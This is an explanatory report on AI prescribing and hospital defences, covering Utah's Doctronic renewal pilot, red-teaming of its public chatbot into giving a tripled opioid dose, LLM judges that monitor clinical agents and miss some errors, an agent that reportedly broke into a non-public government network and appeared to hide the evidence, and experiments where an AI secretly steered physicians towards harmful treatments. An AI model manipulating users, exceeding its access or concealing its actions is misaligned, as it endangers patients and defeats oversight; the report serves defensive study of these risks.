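Doctronic, a New York company, runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would temporarily waive some licensing rules so that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

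The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the path of a renewal:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the label of their current medicine.
2. The software matches the name on the label and checks the prescription with Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
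3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the medicine is working.
4. The AI approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, fills it or refers it to a Doctronic doctor.

The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It isn't allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids. The agreement also limits it to a list of about 190 drugs, which doesn't include the woman's digoxin.

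Human review decreases as the pilot proceeds. In phase one, a doctor checks every renewal for at least the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, a doctor checks every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, doctors check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, which would be far less than the agreement requires.

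If doctors review a random sample of 5% to 10% of renewals, a single wrong renewal has a 90% to 95% chance of escaping review. If the same fault produced 20 wrong renewals, doctors would have a 64% to 88% chance of seeing at least one. Phase three could therefore reveal a general weakness fairly quickly, but it offers little protection against an attack on one patient.

### A tripled opioid dose

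Soon after the launch, researchers at the British security company Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to accept false medical rules, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, called methamphetamine an unrestricted treatment and wrongly said that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Mindgard says it reported the problem twice in January and that Doctronic closed the ticket within two days each time, although the flaws remained.

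Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, says in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah version gets the patient's list of medicines from their records, can renew only what someone has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. The manipulation lasted for one session and affected no other user. Pavelle said a researcher might convince the chatbot to say it will change a prescription, "but it's not actually doing it". Utah's AI office agreed that the findings did not reflect the system in the pilot.

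Mindgard showed that Doctronic's public model would accept false evidence and give dangerous advice, though Mindgard sells AI security testing and had a commercial interest in a striking result. It never tested the Utah system, so it did not show that anyone could get a wrong prescription from that system. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

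Pavelle's argument is convincing for the tripled dose. If the dose comes from a pharmacy record and ordinary code enforces the drug list, nothing the chatbot writes can change the dose or the list. However, published accounts of the pilot mention no outside security test that confirms this design.

The argument is weaker for the AI's own decision about whether a patient should still be taking the drug. The original list included apixaban, a blood thinner. If a manipulated model ignored a patient's report of bleeding and renewed apixaban at the usual dose, the drug, dose and patient would all match the pharmacy's record, so no fixed rule would block the renewal. In phase one, the reviewing doctor could still stop it. Patients have little reason to trick the system like this, as Pavelle suggested when he doubted that there was "a large black market for statins". Someone who wanted to harm a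 patient would have a reason, but would first have to get past the identity check or influence what the patient typed.

A false note can also do harm even if no prescription is automatic. Doctronic's public service lets users move from the chatbot to a video visit with a doctor, and Axios reports that a malicious user could influence medical summaries within a session. A doctor would probably notice a tripled dose of OxyContin, and Pavelle says the company excludes controlled drugs whatever a note contains. But a note that doubled the dose of a blood pressure drug or left out kidney disease would look ordinary, and a hurried doctor might act on it.

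### What the state found

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April, objecting that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. Of the board's 14 members, 11 signed the letter. The state refused the request the next day. Officials argue in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal. This is a fair defence of phase one, but it doesn't apply to phase three.

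About three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the public status page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The page concludes that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". People who try to manipulate the model are not typical users, and the only safeguards the page mentions for them are the hard stops on controlled substances.

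According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that agreement rose to 97% when a second doctor's opinion was counted. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so including that opinion could only raise the rate. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review. None of these figures measures how well the system resists manipulation.

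The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing record leaves out much of what a full EHR may contain, including creatinine results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and discharge summaries. If a hospital stopped a drug last week, the old prescription may still look valid to a system that relies on the dispensing record. The patient's doctor may not notice the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber, although it sends its renewals to Surescripts, where connected EHRs can retrieve them.

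The state decided not to require access to a patient's full record for renewal. In its memorandum, it recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record their reasons if they decline. It points out that many doctors and pharmacists also renew prescriptions with limited information, and that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine blood tests. But some drugs on the list evidently did need closer monitoring, because in the same memorandum the state proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current lab results for patients on three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

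The list is important because it limits the damage when the model is wrong. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown the system is safe. A longer list would help more patients, but each riskier drug added would make safety depend more on the model's judgment.

The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. A month earlier, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) had reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year, so the pilot needed that extension to continue through December 2026.

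Utah has widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the hospital systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined. Legion's system also only renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

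### Can a second model catch a wrong order?

Doctronic says it uses another AI layer, a "guardian", to watch conversations for risky behaviour. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well language models do a related job, using MedAgentBench, a set of clinical tasks on a simulated record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 altered copies, each with one error. Six freely available models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

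A judge that flags everything would catch every error and be useless. Ghafouri therefore measured

Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run)

A perfect judge has a score (Δ) of 1, and one that flags everything has a score of 0. Judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and scored about 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged. Giving them every step, including the data that the record system returned, raised Δ to 0.75 and cut false alarms to 6%.

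The table gives the share of errors caught when the judges saw every step. The rule checker is ordinary software that, for example, recalculates doses and confirms that the agent looked up a required laboratory result.

| Error | Cases | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
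| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Rules and judges miss different errors, so together they caught 97% of them. The remaining misses must all be misreported values, because for every other type of error, either the rules or the majority of judges caught every case. About a fifth of the misreported values got past both. For example, an agent might read a potassium of 2.9 and tell the doctor it is 3.9. Some judges noticed such a contradiction and still rated the run safe.

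MedGemma, the only medical model of the six, was not a better judge for its medical training. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five missed none. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, so a hospital might do better to hide that reasoning from the judge.

False alarms would be a burden in practice. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% of runs contained an error, 63% of the warnings would be correct. A hospital could justify investigating more false alarms for high-risk drugs than for routine ones.

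The study tested mistakes rather than attacks, and real attacks would probably be harder to catch. Both a judge and the rule checker would treat a falsified creatinine value in the record as correct. Text planted to mislead the agent could also mislead the judge, but not the rule checker. The tasks were also short, and the simulated system acknowledged orders without saving them.

### Agents that staff connect themselves

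Drafts, drug limits and judges protect a hospital only from agents that are subject to them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already used agents regularly and another 44% were testing them.

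The 72% figure is a poor guide to how many unapproved agents can write orders, because it covers AI tools of every kind, and even a chatbot that helps with emails would count. Imprivata, the security company behind the survey, also benefits from concern about the problem. But even a few unapproved agents with write access would matter. An agent connected through a doctor's own login could do whatever the doctor can do in the EHR, and the log would probably record its orders under the doctor's name.

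Bettelheim's clearest hospital example is a 2024 leak in Ontario. An automated note-taker made by Otter joined a doctors' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had attacked the note-taker, and no patient's record changed. An agent with similarly unnoticed access to an EHR could have altered orders, one of the risks Bettelheim lists.

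Agents can also exceed their instructions without outside interference. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026. The agent broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the national health programme, then appeared to hide the evidence.

Sean Kelly, an emergency doctor and Imprivata's chief medical officer, wants hospitals to give each agent credentials that allow one task for a limited time. That would restrict the agents a hospital knows about. To find agents it doesn't know about, a hospital would have to check its logs for signs that software is using a clinician's account, such as orders placed faster than a person could type them.

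## Clinicians and pharmacists as the last check

A hospital that accepts only draft orders from an AI agent relies on the clinician who signs them. Utah officials cited a similar safeguard in defense of the renewal pilot, pointing out that a doctor reviewed every prescription. To stop an attack, the reviewer has to heed genuine warnings and doubt false advice, but studies suggest that doctors often do neither.

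### How often doctors override warnings

Doctors dismiss most drug interaction warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Limiting alerts to serious interactions doesn't necessarily stop doctors from overriding them. At the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Of these alerts, they overrode 86.6% of those about combining certain cholesterol drugs with macrolides, the family of antibiotics that includes clarithromycin.

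The woman's doctor would therefore probably dismiss a genuine warning about taking clarithromycin with digoxin. An attacker who suppressed the warning would change her treatment only in the cases where the doctor would have heeded it, perhaps one in five.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor may plan extra blood tests. To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review a sample of them against set criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collected the results of 23 such studies.

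| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs that are risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers within a study agreed closely, so the wide ranges probably come from differences between the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria. A hospital therefore has to review its own overrides rather than rely on a figure from this table.

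Kidney alerts matter most for the man with the blood clot, whose enoxaparin dose depends on his creatinine. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. If that sample is typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed more than half of the kidney alerts. However, the sample came from only 35 prescribers, so the true share could be quite different.

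Doctors did better in a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 providers who overrode most often. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangers such as sharp drops in blood pressure and heart damage.

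### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means dismissing alerts because there are too many or because too many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook true ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one large academic medical centre showed its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review classed as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that excess alerts also make pharmacists more likely to miss severe warnings.

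The kidney alert study fits this account. Prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among other prescribers. But the first group may have treated more patients for whom an override was reasonable, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

A high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure this fatigue. They argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would ignore all types of alert about equally. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides, which suggests that doctors had misjudged those warnings. Cutting the number of alerts would not correct that misjudgment, and it could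 remove some alerts that matter.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This takes more work than counting overrides, because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate. It would also help a hospital notice that an attacker was wearing its staff down.

### Two hundred extra false alerts

Suppose a risk model monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it alerts for 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 90%, so it also alerts falsely for 10% of the other 980, or 98 patients. An attacker then adds 200 more false alerts without changing the true ones.

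| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | 98 | 298 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 5% |
| Time to check them all, at five minutes each | 9.5 hours | 26 hours |

The model's sensitivity is still 80%, so a test of how many deteriorating patients it detects would show no problem. But if staff still have time to check only 114 alerts and can't tell which are false, they will reach about 6 of the 16 true ones. The attacker has in effect suppressed the other ten, even though they still appear on the screen. Staff who checked the highest scores first would miss fewer, unless the false alerts also had high scores.

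A flood this large is easy to see because it almost triples the number of alerts. If 114 is a typical week's total, the control chart that hospitals can use to monitor alert rules would have an upper limit of about 146. An attacker who stayed just below that limit could add only 32 false alerts a week. The share of true alerts would fall to 11%, and staff who could check only 114 alerts would miss three or four true ones. If the attack continued for weeks, staff could detect it with a chart that also flags long runs above the average.

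### Accepting wrong advice

The habit of dismissing warnings at least gives some protection against fake ones. When the system suggests a diagnosis or treatment, the greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too much.

This has already led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Nordeck, the doctor who advised McAfee's researchers, predicted the same mistake if someone sent a false rhythm to a central station. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased the overall number of prescribing errors.

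Experiments with deliberately wrong advice measure the effect more directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

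| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. An attacker could build trust in the same way, for example with a backdoored model that gives good advice until the trigger appears.

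Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

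That difference understates the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the suggestions in the group with errors were still sound. If all of the decline came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about twice as much. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

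One of the planted errors resembled the false evidence used in prompt injection. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the case of a woman with drooping eyelids, increasing weakness and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been given. Anyone who looked for that test in the case notes would not have found it.

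### Explanations and citations

Developers often suggest a model should explain its advice so a clinician can check it. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

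Explanations may do beginners more harm than good. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Citations have benefits as well as risks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model's answers led them to correct 110 mistakes but also to abandon 23 right answers.

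Those harmful reversals depended on whether the citations looked convincing. When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible. Still, an attacker who plants a false guideline where a model will retrieve it gives the doctor a citation that actually supports the wrong answer.

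### An AI instructed to mislead

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice was fixed in advance. A chatbot can also answer a doctor's questions and bring the conversation back to the attacker's preferred treatment. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, published in October 2026 as *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*.

Researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions in anonymised cases with help from an AI model. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct option and the other to steer them towards a harmful one. Experts had agreed beforehand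 which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision while using the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected it was steering or manipulating them.

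The fall from 83% to 25% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because some of it is the loss of help from the other version of the AI, which was guiding the physicians towards the right answer. The physicians also worked from anonymised case material, with no patient to examine. The researchers controlled the model's instructions, as a dishonest vendor or an intruder in the software could. Someone who can only plant a sentence in a patient's notes would have less control over the conversation.

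Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection from clinical experience, but *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by Xu at Columbia University, reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice much better than medical students. The physicians could compare an explanation with what they already knew. The results may differ partly because everyone in the neurocritical care experiment was already a physician in the field, so it included no real beginners. A model that can respond to an expert's doubts may also be harder to resist than a single wrong explanation, though neither study tested this.

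People outside medicine have the same difficulty. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers secretly promoted a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option by about five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. User satisfaction therefore can't show whether someone has tampered with a model.

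### When doctors improve on bad advice

The best evidence on the other side comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult sepsis cases and asked how much fluid and blood pressure medication to give. An AI model's recommendations were often poor, and physicians who always followed its single recommended treatment would have chosen an optimal plan 31.8% of the time. With AI advice, physicians chose an optimal plan in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

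The physicians still took the model's advice into account. They chose its exact plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% among those who had not seen it, and they were about as likely to do so when the plan was poor. But many others changed a poor plan slightly, for example by giving a little less fluid, and ended up with a good one. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

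This model's mistakes were accidental, and a good plan was often close to the one it recommended. An attacker can choose a recommendation too far from the right one for a small adjustment to help. The cases also offered many reasonable-looking combinations of fluid and medication, whereas a choice between clarithromycin and another antibiotic leaves nothing to adjust. The result still shows that a wrong recommendation need not lead to a wrong decision, and that counting bad outputs can overstate the harm to patients.

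### What pharmacists and nurses can stop

Pharmacists and nurses also catch many wrong orders before they reach the patient. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital where software reviews prescriptions before they are issued. Each type of problem has one of three review levels, and the study recommends that pharmacists adjust these levels according to risk.

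| Review level | Alerts | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Overall, the hospital intercepted about a third of the prescriptions that the software flagged. The most serious problems had the highest alert level, so the level itself doesn't explain all of the difference in interception rates. But someone with administrator rights could sabotage the system by moving a dangerous drug combination from mandatory to reminder. The alert would appear as often as before, so a chart of alert counts would look normal, but far more of the prescriptions would go through.

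These figures also cover only problems that the software recognised. If someone has falsified the man's creatinine, the software may miss the problem with his enoxaparin order. A pharmacist who opens his record will see the same false value, and so can offer a second opinion about the dose but no new information about his kidneys. To catch the change, the pharmacist would need the laboratory's own copy of the result or a fresh blood sample.

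Nurses have an advantage here because they are with the patient. They can weigh the patient, take a pulse by hand, ask which drugs the patient takes at home, and see how much fluid has left an infusion bag. None of that information passes through the interface engine or the EHR before it reaches them. But a nurse who only scans a barcode and accepts the settings on a pump gives up most of this advantage.

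Time pressure can remove the pharmacist's check. Many hospitals keep drugs on the ward in automated cabinets, which let nurses take some drugs in an emergency before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* reports that nurses also use this override when nothing is urgent, sometimes because of queues at the cabinet. A wrong order can then reach the patient without a pharmacist's review.

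Staff who notice a problem also need the power to stop the order. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override an interaction alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. The pharmacist explained the danger before the doctor could continue. Doctors could not override an alert with a careless click, but they still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, including 111 for drug pairs that should not be given together. Many of those decisions may have been sound, since the doctors had heard the risks. The pharmacists could advise, but apparently the doctors made the final decision.

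Parkview was slow to find the cause even though its nurses could point to an empty field on the pump, and someone who reports a plausible false value will have less evidence. A ward can make such reports easier by letting any nurse or pharmacist hold a high-risk drug until somebody repeats the measurement, without having to prove first that the record is wrong.

As Bettelheim reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), researchers found that doctors who go against an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors believe this, some will follow recommendations they would otherwise have questioned, including ones an attacker has changed.

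## Engineering defences in a hospital deployment

Clinicians can't reliably spot a false value that looks ordinary, so a hospital needs controls that work before anyone reads the value. It also needs a second source to check the value against, and a way to keep treating patients while it repairs the damage.

### Controls along the data path

No single control covers the whole path from a device to an order. Each has its own blind spot and its own running cost.

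| Step | Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and pumps | A separate network | Intruders on other hospital computers | Someone who controls a permitted server or can touch the device | Keeping the firewall rules correct |
| Messages | Signed results | Changes in transit or in the interface engine | Changes made in the laboratory system | Work by several vendors |
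| Records | Comparison with earlier results | Large jumps | Small changes | Repeat tests and false alarms |
| Rules and drug tables | A second approval and automatic tests | One person's bad edit | A biased rule that both people accept | Slower updates |
| AI tools | Minimum permissions | Orders and edits the tool never needed to make | Bad advice to a clinician | More setup, and more drafts to sign |
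| Orders and pumps | Dose limits outside the model | Extreme doses, whatever the model writes | A wrong dose within the limits | Some blocked doses that were correct |

Network separation is the defence with the most detailed public instructions. In 2018 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations*, a guide based on a laboratory network with pumps from several manufacturers. The guide describes a hospital network divided into zones by firewalls. The pumps have their own zone, and each pump must present a digital certificate to join the wireless network. With this separation, an infected office computer can't send anything directly to a pump.

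This separation would have made the B. Braun attack much harder, because the attack began with access to the pump's network. It gives little protection if an intruder takes over the server that manages the pumps, since the firewall has to let that server's traffic through. Someone also has to keep an up-to-date record of what every device legitimately connects to, and a rule that is too strict can cut a monitor off from its central station.

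Signed results protect the next step. When the laboratory approves the man's creatinine, its system could calculate

s = Sign(k; patient, test, value, unit, time)

Here k is a secret key that only the laboratory system holds. The EHR checks s with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed 2.5 to 2.3. The interface engine must still rewrite the message for the EHR, so it would pass on the original five fields and the signature unchanged, along with its translation. The EHR would then compare the two versions. If the EHR kept the signature and rechecked it whenever software used the result, it would also detect a later change in the database.

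The laboratory system, the engine and the EHR usually come from different companies, and all three would have to support this. The hospital also has to decide what to do with a result when a key has expired. Discarding it could hurt a patient, so it is safer to show it with a warning that it is unverified.

Checks on the values themselves are cheaper. A rule that prompts for confirmation whenever a patient's creatinine moves by more than 0.5 from one day to the next would miss the false 2.3. Because the man's enoxaparin dose changes at a clearance of 30, a second rule could prompt for confirmation of any clearance between 27 and 33. It would flag the 30.4 that a creatinine of 2.3 produces, but it would also flag his true clearance of 28, and false alarms like this make such rules unpopular.

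An attacker who knew both rules could enter a creatinine of 2.1. That changes the value by only 0.4 and gives a clearance of 33.3, so both rules would accept it.

The hospital can require a second person to approve each edit to an alert rule or drug table, and can test the rule on invented patients before the edit goes live. The digoxin rule should fire for a test patient with a potassium of 2.9 but not for one with 4.2. These tests should also run after every update to the drug database, because the amiodarone alert in Boston failed when someone changed a drug code without touching the rule. A test patient with the new code and a year-old prescription would have exposed the fault the same day. Software can also compare the live rules with the approved copies every night, which catches edits that don't change how often a rule fires.

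A hospital can give AI tools narrower permissions than "read" or "write". SMART on FHIR can tie an access token to one patient, so a sentence planted in one patient's letter could not make an agent order drugs for anyone else. The hospital can also split an agent in two. One part reads outside documents and has no write access, and the other writes drafts but receives only a few coded fields from the first, such as a drug and a dose. Planted text could still corrupt those fields, but it could not make the second part do anything else. These permissions limit the harm from attacks that get past text filters and judgment checks.

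Dose limits belong in the ordering system, the pharmacy system and the pump, where no model can rewrite them. A limit adjusted for the patient's kidney function is tight, but it relies on the recorded creatinine, which could be false. A fixed maximum for each drug doesn't use the patient's record, so false data can't affect it, but it has to be high enough for every patient. It would stop a tenfold overdose of enoxaparin and still allow 72 mg every 12 hours, which is the correct dose for many people of the man's weight.

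### Three checks that read the same number

Several imperfect checks can add up to a very good one. Suppose a dosing rule misses 10% of wrong orders, a pharmacist misses 20% and an AI judge misses 50%. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01

Of 1,000 wrong orders, the rule would let 100 through. The pharmacist would miss 20 of those 100, and the judge would miss 10 of those 20, so even the weak third check would halve the remaining errors.

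The calculation assumes that an order the first check missed is no harder than average for the next check to catch. The altered creatinine result breaks that assumption because the rule, the pharmacist and the judge all work from the same number. If the record shows 1.0, all three can approve a double dose.

Even a small share of such cases can greatly raise the combined miss rate. Suppose 5% of all wrong orders rest on a false stored value that none of the three checks can detect, and their overall miss rates stay at 10%, 20% and 50%. Their miss rates on the remaining orders are then about 5.3%, 15.8% and 47.4%. Together they miss 5% plus 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 × 0.474, or about 5.4% of wrong orders. That is more than five times the 1% the hospital would get by multiplying the overall miss rates. A fourth check that reads the same record could not bring the combined rate below 5%.

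A useful extra check therefore needs its own source of information, even if it is less accurate than the ones already in place.

| Check on the man's order | Where its information comes from | Stored creatinine of 1.0 | Stored creatinine of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing rule | The false value | Misses it | Misses it |
| AI judge that sees only this result | The false value | Misses it | Misses it |
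| Comparison with yesterday's result | An older value in the same record | Catches it | Misses it |
| Comparison with the laboratory's copy | The laboratory system | Catches it | Catches it |
| New blood sample, result by telephone | The patient | Catches it | Gives the right dose, but 2.5 may look like normal variation |

Comparing the result with yesterday's is only a partly independent check, because an attacker who can alter one value in the record can usually alter two. If the attacker controls the interface engine, the result from a new blood sample passes through the same engine and may arrive with the same false value. The laboratory therefore has to phone the result through, or the ward has to use its own bedside analyser.

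Of these defences, comparing every result with the laboratory's copy gives the most protection for the effort. It needs a read-only connection that bypasses the interface engine, and software can do it overnight for the whole hospital. A nightly run would come too late for the man's first dose, so for a few dangerous drugs the comparison should happen when the doctor places the order. Genuine corrections by the laboratory would cause some mismatches, which someone would have to investigate. If the attacker has changed the laboratory system too, the comparison could miss the change, and staff would have to test the patient's blood again to find the true value.

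### Patching around patients

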